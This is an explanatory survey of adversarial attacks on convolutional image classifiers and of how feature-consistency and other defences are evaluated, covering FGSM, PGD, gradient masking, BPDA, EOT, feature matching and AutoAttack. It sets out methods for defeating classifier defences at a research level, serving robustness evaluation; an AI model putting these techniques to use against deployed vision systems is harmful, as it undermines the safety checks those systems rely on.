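# Feature-consistency defences for convolutional neural networks and how they hold up against adaptive attacks

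## Why small changes to an image mislead a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to an image by passing it through a series of layers. CNNs label ordinary photographs very accurately, but an attacker can often make a CNN mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported such images for deep networks and found them hard to reconcile with the same networks' good results on ordinary test images. They guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but spread as densely as the rational numbers, so that one lies close to almost every test image.

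Researchers have since proposed many defences, including feature-consistency defences, which train the network so that its internal features keep a fixed pattern for each class. This is meant to stop small changes to the image from disturbing the features enough to change the label. Whether it can work depends on how a CNN computes its answer, how an attacker searches for a harmful change, and why harmful changes exist.

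### From pixels to class scores

Most research on these defences uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across these numbers. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For a filter w of k × k weights and a single-channel input X, the output at row i and column j is

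output(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) · X(i + m − 1, j + n − 1), with m and n running from 1 to k.

A filter applies the same weights at every position, so one that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The grid of responses is called a feature map. A layer with C filters produces C feature maps, then applies a nonlinear function to every entry, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer convolves the resulting maps. The distance between one filter position and the next is called the stride. Many layers use a stride greater than one, which makes the maps smaller as the network gets deeper.

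Near the end, a pooling step reduces each feature map to one number, either its average or its maximum. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, write the network as f(x) = h(P(g(x))), where g is the stack of convolutional layers, P the pooling and h the classifier. All the numbers the network computes between the image and the class scores are latent features. The classifier is often a single linear layer that takes the pooled features u and computes a raw score, or logit, z_c = w_c · u + b_c for each class c. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

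### Budgets, and two ways to spend them

An attack adds a perturbation δ to an image x, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size. Researchers mainly measure this size with two norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, √(Σ δᵢ²), with a usual budget of 0.5. These budgets permit different attacks. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget, whereas an l2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5. Researchers use both norms as proxies for whether a change is too small to notice because they are easy to compute with.

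Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. This figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbations within that budget, because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network.

To find a perturbation, an attacker with full access to the network uses the same tool as the engineer who trained it. Training computes the gradient of a loss L, a number that is large when the answer is wrong, with respect to the network's weights θ, and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the image to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced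 the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label. The gradient has one entry for each pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. FGSM moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 produced an error rate of 99.9% in a linear classifier and 89.4% in a multi-layer network. A convolutional network on a rescaled version of CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1.

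One step is a crude search, since the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack starts from a random point within the budget. It takes a step of size α, and the projection Π then brings the result back within the budget. For an l∞ budget, Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the ε limit. For an l2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the total perturbation whenever its length exceeds ε.

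In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a CNN with two convolutional layers on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD.

| l∞ budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

FGSM and PGD are almost equally effective at small perturbation budgets. At a budget of 0.15, testing with FGSM alone would give a robust accuracy almost twice as high as testing with PGD.

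Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard attack with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. An important exception is gradient masking, where the gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

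### Adversarial training

If an attacker can compute harmful images, so can the defender, who can then train on them. Mądry and colleagues put this as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights. The outer part is the defence, which finds weights that keep this worst loss small on average (E) over the images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network and then updates the weights on the results. A classical theorem justifies this update for smooth functions and exact maxima. A network with ReLUs and an approximate attack meets neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

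On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255 during training, the network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. Ordinary training gave the same architecture 95.2% clean accuracy, so the protection lowered it by about eight points. Each update also required about eight gradient computations instead of one, because seven attack steps came before it. Two variants that needed less computation failed. Networks trained on one-step FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to those examples and had no resistance to PGD, and small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

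These drawbacks explain much of the interest in defences that train without adversarial examples, perhaps using random noise instead. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, but it is a very poor substitute for an attack, as a short calculation shows.

### Random noise and the worst case

In a simple example, a linear classifier gives a CIFAR-10 image x, which has 3,072 values, the score s(x) = w · x + b. A positive score means one class and a negative score means another. The weights all have the same magnitude m, but some are positive and some are negative.

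Now add random noise, drawn independently and uniformly between −ε and ε for each value. Noise of this kind has variance ε²/3 per value. The changes to the score partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total shift is

ε · ‖w‖₂ / √3 = ε · m · √3072 / √3 = 32 εm.

An attacker with the same budget avoids the cancellation. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes every term push the same way, and the score shifts by

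ε · ‖w‖₁ = 3072 εm,

where the l1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The worst perturbation is thus 96 times as strong as a typical random one, although no single pixel value moves further than the noise might have moved it.

With ε = 8/255, random noise shifts the score by about m, while the attack shifts it by about 96m. If an image's score is 10m on the correct side of zero, random noise would have to shift it by ten standard deviations to change the label, which in practice never happens. An attacker can change the label by shifting each value by less than one brightness step, about a tenth of the budget ε. Tests with random noise therefore don't reveal the classifier's vulnerability to the attack.

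The factor of 96 is the largest possible for an input of this size. In general, the factor is √3 · ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂, which falls when the weights are concentrated on fewer input values. For example, equal weights on only 300 values would give a factor of 30. The maximum rises with image size and is 672 for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran a control experiment that fits the calculation, even though a deep network does not compute a linear score. They trained networks on MNIST images with random noise as large as the attacker's budget. Under FGSM, these networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of images, depending on the type of noise, close to the 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%.

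"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes adversarial examples to the way networks built from ReLUs and similar units behave almost linearly over short distances. This makes the networks easy to train, but it also means that tiny changes across thousands of input dimensions can add up to a large change in the output. The explanation is exact for linear classifiers and a hypothesis for deep networks, though the success of a one-step attack derived from it is good evidence in its favour. It does not explain why training makes a network sensitive to changes that mean nothing to a person.

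### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

One possible cause is the data itself. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker can perturb each image within the budget. Training for accuracy rewards the use of any useful feature, including those that a small perturbation can reverse. On this view, an adversarial example contains real evidence for the wrong class, but people cannot see it.

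"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which each training image was perturbed slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen target class. The image was then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new training set looks wrongly labelled: a picture of a dog carries the label "cat" but looks the same as the original. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. The invisible perturbations must therefore have carried information that also applies to real photographs.

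A second version of the experiment replaces the random targets with a fixed rule, so that every dog, say, becomes a "cat". This controls for the possibility that the perturbations leaked a little visible evidence for the target class. Visible evidence now points consistently to the wrong answer and should hurt accuracy on the test set, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

The experiment shows that such fragile features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues themselves mention a way to construct adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks without labels on images containing only the fragile features, then measured how useful what they learned was relative to training on ordinary images. With contrastive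 learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as related, this ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.433, compared with 0.791 for images built from robust features. The fragile features therefore look more like shortcuts for one kind of training than general properties of the objects.

The same work weakened another of the 2019 findings. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set containing only the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced considerable robust accuracy. When Li and colleagues tested such a classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, little of that robustness remained. Cleaning the data alone does not seem to be enough, so the training procedure may also matter.

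### What gradient descent builds into the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, prove that for one kind of data, training on unperturbed inputs produces a network that is accurate but vulnerable to small input changes. In their model, each input is x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d orthogonal building blocks, z gives the amount of each block, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with k much smaller than d, just as a photograph contains only a few of all possible objects and textures. The label, +1 or −1, is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of z. The learner is a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent.

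After training, a typical useful neuron has weights of the form

wᵢ ≈ (one building block) + (a very small amount of all the other blocks).

The small remainder, which they call a dense mixture, arises because the sum of all the blocks, weighted as in the label, always correlates slightly with the label, so each gradient step adds a little of that sum. The mixture has almost no effect on a normal input, which contains few blocks and so barely overlaps with it. But a perturbation that contains a little of every block overlaps with the mixture in every neuron at once. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear score, but this account also explains where the harmful weights come from.

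Under the theorem, the network has nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy against perturbations much smaller than the signal. Neither more data nor longer training helps, and the result holds even when the Gaussian noise in the data is larger than the signal. The harmful direction depends only on the data, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly, and in the model this is enough for nearly perfect robust accuracy.

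The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers two classes and a network with one hidden layer, no convolution and fixed output weights, and the proof raises the neurons' thresholds by hand during training. The loss is the ordinary logistic loss with a penalty on large weights, so the theorem does not cover a loss with an added penalty on the latent features and cannot rule out the feature-consistency defences. It does show that good accuracy under noise is no evidence of robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran experiments on two real convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-34. In both, the weights of most neurons after adversarial training remained close to their clean-trained values, as the theorem would predict, while ResNet-34's robust accuracy against a small l2 attack rose from 0% to over 42%.

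Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, later proved that a related fault arises in a different type of data. They consider k clusters of points in d dimensions, with centres at right angles to each other and at distance √d from the origin. Each of two labels covers several clusters, as "animal" might cover cats, dogs and horses. A network that gave each cluster its own neuron could withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. Gradient descent instead makes every neuron for a label respond to roughly the average of that label's centres. An attacker can then mislead the network by pushing against all the centres at once, with a perturbation whose length is of order √(d/k), which is smaller by a factor of √k.

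If the training labels name the cluster and not just the broad class, gradient descent in this model finds the robust solution. The proof requires the number of dimensions, d, to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. Ignoring constants, that would mean billions of dimensions for ten clusters, but a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, training with all ten labels gave higher robust accuracy on a two-way task than training with the two merged labels. Finer labels alone don't make a network robust, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and remain easy to attack. But the result suggests that the way a network arranges features within and between classes affects its robustness, and feature-consistency defences are based on a similar intuition.

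### Features that share neurons

Another recent explanation starts from a shortage of space. Networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons, by storing them as overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural images because few features are active together, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly, in whatever combination changes feature j the most.

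Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased superposition and, apart from one dip, vulnerability to attack. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they estimated superposition indirectly, by how well an auxiliary network could reconstruct the activations from a small number of features. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which is consistent with less superposition but does not show that superposition caused the vulnerability.

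*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses the overlaps between class directions to derive the best l2 attack on a toy linear network with a narrow middle layer. PGD found perturbations that closely matched this attack, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks in 5% of cases when their features were arranged differently and in 98% when the arrangements were nearly the same.

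The evidence is more mixed for real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attack well (a correlation of 0.89), but the network's clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, clean accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about the attacks on the more accurate classifier. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, but the study did not measure it in this way.

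Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. That caution seems right, because in Allen-Zhu and Li's model the building blocks fit into the available dimensions without any overlap, and clean training still produces a fragile network. The results differ partly because of how they count successful attacks. In the toy task, Stevinson and colleagues recompute the correct label after the perturbation and discard attacks that change it, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li hold the network to the original label. None of these explanations excludes the others, and nobody has measured how much each contributes in a full-sized CNN.

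### The part played by convolution and pooling

Very little of this is specific to CNNs. Linear classifiers and vision transformers have adversarial examples too, and none of the theorems above concerns a convolutional network. Convolution adds the repeated use of each filter, so a pattern that raises a filter's response in one place can do the same elsewhere. An attacker can therefore try to shift a whole feature map in one direction.

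Pooling then determines how much of the shift reaches the classifier. Xu and colleagues prove that if the changes to the entries of an H × W feature map are random, independent and zero on average, the probability that average pooling lets through a shift of at least γ is at most 2 exp(−2HWγ² / (b − a)²), where a and b are the smallest and largest possible changes to an entry. This bound shrinks as the map grows, because averaging over more entries cancels more of the disturbance. With max pooling, the corresponding bound gets worse on larger maps, because more entries mean more chances for a large change.

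An attacker's changes are neither independent nor zero on average. If every entry in a feature map rises by the same amount, the average rises by that amount too, whatever the map's size. However, Xu and colleagues found that enlarging the feature maps before average pooling, by upsampling the image or reducing the strides, improved both clean and robust accuracy in several standard CNNs. The evidence for the improvement under attack is experimental, since the proof covers only noise.

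## How a defence is tested against an attacker who knows it

Robust accuracy is only an upper bound because an attack can miss perturbations that work, and there are too many to try them all. An attacker who could only raise or lower each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget would still have 2³⁰⁷² perturbations to try, a number with 925 digits.

One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, so its designers have to make a plausible case that no attack would succeed. A mathematical proof would settle the matter for the images it covers. However, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that provable methods usually need a specially designed network and guaranteed far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

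Testers assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs' principle. The designer of a cipher may keep the key secret but must expect the enemy to learn the algorithm. For a classifier, the attacker gets the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, which makes the attack white-box. According to Carlini and colleagues, defenders may keep a value secret only if they can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the network. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to the network's outputs does not, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The attacker must still stay within the budget for which the designers claimed robustness.

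An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of a particular defence and aimed at its weak point. Standard attacks with default settings are a poor substitute because researchers tuned them on earlier defences, and a new defence may disable them by accident.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

Gradient masking stops PGD from finding adversarial examples that still exist, so a network with masked gradients can get the same score as a robust one in a test that uses only PGD.

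Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three forms of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because some step is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight evenly spaced levels. A tiny change in a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD stays where it started. Yet a change of 8/255 can push about 44% of possible pixel values across a rounding threshold, so an attacker can still change many of the rounded values.

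Random gradients occur when a defence adds randomness to the network or the image, so the gradient for one random draw poorly predicts the gradient for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients typically come from long computations, such as passing the image through a cleaning network many times. The gradient is then a product of many derivatives, and this product can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Designers can cause any of these problems unintentionally.

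Athalye and colleagues looked for masked gradients in nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the designers had chosen. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it were the only two that did not rely on masked gradients.

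### Restoring a useful gradient

Against a random defence, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over the random draws r. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y)

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over independent random draws, then passes the average to PGD or another standard attack. Averaging over 25 draws reduces the random error to a fifth of that from a single draw, but takes 25 times as long to compute.

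For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Many defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image and changes it only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attacker runs g exactly when computing the network's output, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

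In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient at the rounded image, and uses that gradient to change the original. The same method works for a layer deep inside the network if the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates it. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker should use the approximation only to compute the gradient. Using it to compute the output as well made the attack useless against one of the 2018 defences and many times weaker against another.

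An attacker can also attack without using the defended network's gradient. A black-box attack may try random changes to the input and keep those that lower the correct class's score. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a substitute network, ideally one as similar as possible but without the defence, and tries them on the defended network.

### A loss that survives rescaling

Masking can also result from the attacker's choice of loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

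(p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓ z_i, summed over all wrong classes i.

When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to one and every other probability is close to zero, so all the terms are tiny.

Suppose a network gives four classes the logits 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.982 and the second 0.018. The gradient is small but usable, especially for an l∞ attack, which uses only its signs. Multiplying the network's logits by 100 gives 1000, 600, 200 and 0. The order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class is now about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, while the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating point is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer rounds the probability to zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and PGD never leaves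 its starting point.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss without this weakness, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = − (z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the logits above, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once it is wrong. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because the second-largest would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow.

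Ordinary training can give a network large logits, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. PGD barely reduced its accuracy until they divided the logits by a constant, without changing any of the network's classifications. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identified underflow and rounding as the main sources of errors in computed gradients. In Yu's experiments, attacks using cross-entropy with suitably rescaled logits were stronger than those using the DLR loss.

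### Aiming at a class, or at another image's features

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer. It tends to move towards whichever wrong class seems closest at first, and it may never reach that class. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can run it once for each of the nine wrong classes and needs only one success. Croce and Hein compared the two versions of their DLR attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, and the targeted version did better in 35 of 36 cases.

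Targeted attacks still help against recent networks, but the gain is smaller. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured 70.28% robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network with untargeted cross-entropy, 68.23% with untargeted DLR and 67.29% with targeted DLR. The targeted attack took seven times as long. An untargeted attack that began with cross-entropy then switched to DLR, with some extra steps in between, lowered robust accuracy to 67.44% without the added time.

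The attacker can also ignore the class scores and work on the latent features. In feature matching, the attacker picks an ordinary image x* from another class and a layer h inside the network, then looks for the perturbation within the budget that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − h(x*)‖²

If this distance gets close to zero, every later layer computes almost the same result as for x*. The network therefore gives the label of x*, and a detector that inspects those features finds nothing unusual. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that feature matching is effective against many defences that try to detect adversarial examples. It is also an obvious attack to try on a feature-consistency defence, because the class patterns give the attacker a clear target to imitate. The defence can work only if the attacker cannot reach the patterns of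 other classes within the budget, which is what feature matching tests.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 researchers had all these tools, but each team chose its own attacks and settings, which made results hard to compare. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack and recommended it as a minimum test for every new defence. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four.

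| Attack | How it searches | What it catches | Largest gap to the best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on the cross-entropy, with automatic step sizes | Robustness that is due to a badly chosen step size; many random defences | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search on the DLR loss, for nine wrong classes | Vanishing gradients caused by large logits | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Some masked networks on which raising a loss fails | 59 points |
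| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the output scores | Missing or misleading gradients | 70 points |

For each attack, the last column gives the largest gap, on any deterministic network in the study, between robust accuracy under that attack and under the most successful of the four. Targeted APGD-DLR was the most reliable, but each of the other three, used alone, would have badly overstated the robustness of at least one network.

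APGD (Auto-PGD) begins with steps of twice the budget, which take it quickly across the permitted region. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point so far. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, so running it for many steps does not guarantee a strong attack.

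Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent conference papers, 43 trained for l∞ robustness and six for l2. They used the original networks where available and retrained the rest with the designers' code. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. For randomised defences, AutoAttack averaged gradients over 20 draws and left out FAB, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests. AutoAttack was not tailored to any particular defence, so many of the original evaluations must have been weaker than even a good standard test.

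The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04%, the published figure that Croce and Hein list, to 44.04%. (The 2017 paper gives a slightly different figure, 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.) The 44.04% score, at a budget of 8/255, is a useful yardstick for defences of that period. Several supposedly leading defences scored lower, so they gave less protection than plain adversarial training, whatever their designers had reported. It is no longer a high score, as the recent networks tested by Al-Najjar and Jelasity show.

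### Thirteen defences, each with its own attack

A fixed set of attacks cannot be tailored to each new defence, so Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences and designed an attack for each. Hardly any designers of defences used such adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences using only known techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended network. The thirteen defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

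Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they tested, but they had picked them to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not measure how often published defences fail. They did choose the defences before they knew the results, and they reported every case. They also showed their attacks to the defences' designers, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

An attack should start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add complications only if that fails. It should cover the whole defence, including any preprocessing of the image, because an attack on a simplified copy may not work on the real defence. When a defence has many components, often only one or two matter, and the attacker can concentrate on those. If one objective is hard to optimise, a targeted attack or feature matching may be easier. If the gradient is not useful, the attacker may be able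 to optimise the same loss with a black-box search.

The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always indicates a stronger attack. Cross-entropy can fail this condition. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.20 and each of the nine wrong classes with about 0.09. The loss is 1.61, but the label is still correct. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, which makes the label wrong with a loss of only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and fail, even with a perfect search.

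Some designers add adversarial training to their own method and report that the combination is better than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component weakens the attack used in training, the network trains on examples that are too easy and has little resistance to a stronger attack.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion predates AI agents that write attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well such agents do so.

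### Sanity checks and what they miss

Testers can catch many faulty evaluations by comparing attacks whose order of strength they know in advance. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking, and Carlini and colleagues later expanded them into a longer checklist. The main checks are these:

- An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as an attack with one step.
- A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack, because it has all the same information and more.
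- A larger budget should produce more successes, since it includes every perturbation that a smaller one permits.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack should succeed on every image. An l∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can then do better than guessing.
- Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
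- Doubling the number of steps should not change the result much. If it does, the attack had not finished.

A clear failure on one of these checks means that the attack is not working properly and that the robust accuracy it produced is unreliable. A sound evaluation therefore has to pass them, but passing is not sufficient, because the checks mostly compare attacks with one another. If the defence weakens all the attacks for the same reason, they can still rank in the expected order while all missing the same adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues go further and call their full checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some of its items do not apply to every defence, and even the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy all of them.

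Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a defence, Parametric Noise Injection, that shows none of the five warning signs. It adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during adversarial training how much to add. On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network had 50.94% robust accuracy under PGD without the noise and 60.60% with it. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise.

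Designers still rely on checks for gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) argues that its defence does not mask gradients, partly because attacks succeed more often with more steps and larger budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) relies on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack, particularly Square Attack, which needs no gradients. This evidence makes masking less likely, but it does not replace an attack designed for the specific defence.

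In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) check for problems while an attack is running instead of comparing final scores. They distinguish six failures. The gradient may be unavailable, or too noisy to use. The attack may stop before it has converged, or get stuck in a flat region where even an unlimited budget doesn't help. It may fool a substitute network but not the real defence. Finally, the code may discard a successful result. PGD in the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks returned the last point of the search, even if an earlier point had fooled the network. They give an automatic indicator and a suggested remedy for each failure, but could not automate the design of a better loss.

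The indicators were tested on defences with known faults, using 100 test images for each. Defensive distillation trains a network in a way that saturates its last layer. Its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the logits instead of the softmax probabilities. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so a slight change in the image can switch many activations on or off. Its robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9% when the attack averaged the gradient over slightly altered images, took more steps and kept the best point, compared with 28% under APGD-DLR alone.

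As with the older checks, a stronger attack may still exist even when none of the indicators is triggered. Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust networks with APGD, and on each network the attack failed on at least two of ten images even with an unlimited budget. The reported robustness of these networks may therefore be too high, but the indicator does not measure by how much.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

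AutoAttack is now the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, but it is slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives times of about 115 and 177 hours for the two leading CIFAR-10 networks on one V100 graphics processor. Some researchers therefore run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used 40 steps instead of 100, which raised the robust accuracies by about half a point compared with the leaderboard. That difference hardly matters when networks are compared under identical settings, but it could change the result of a close comparison with a published score.

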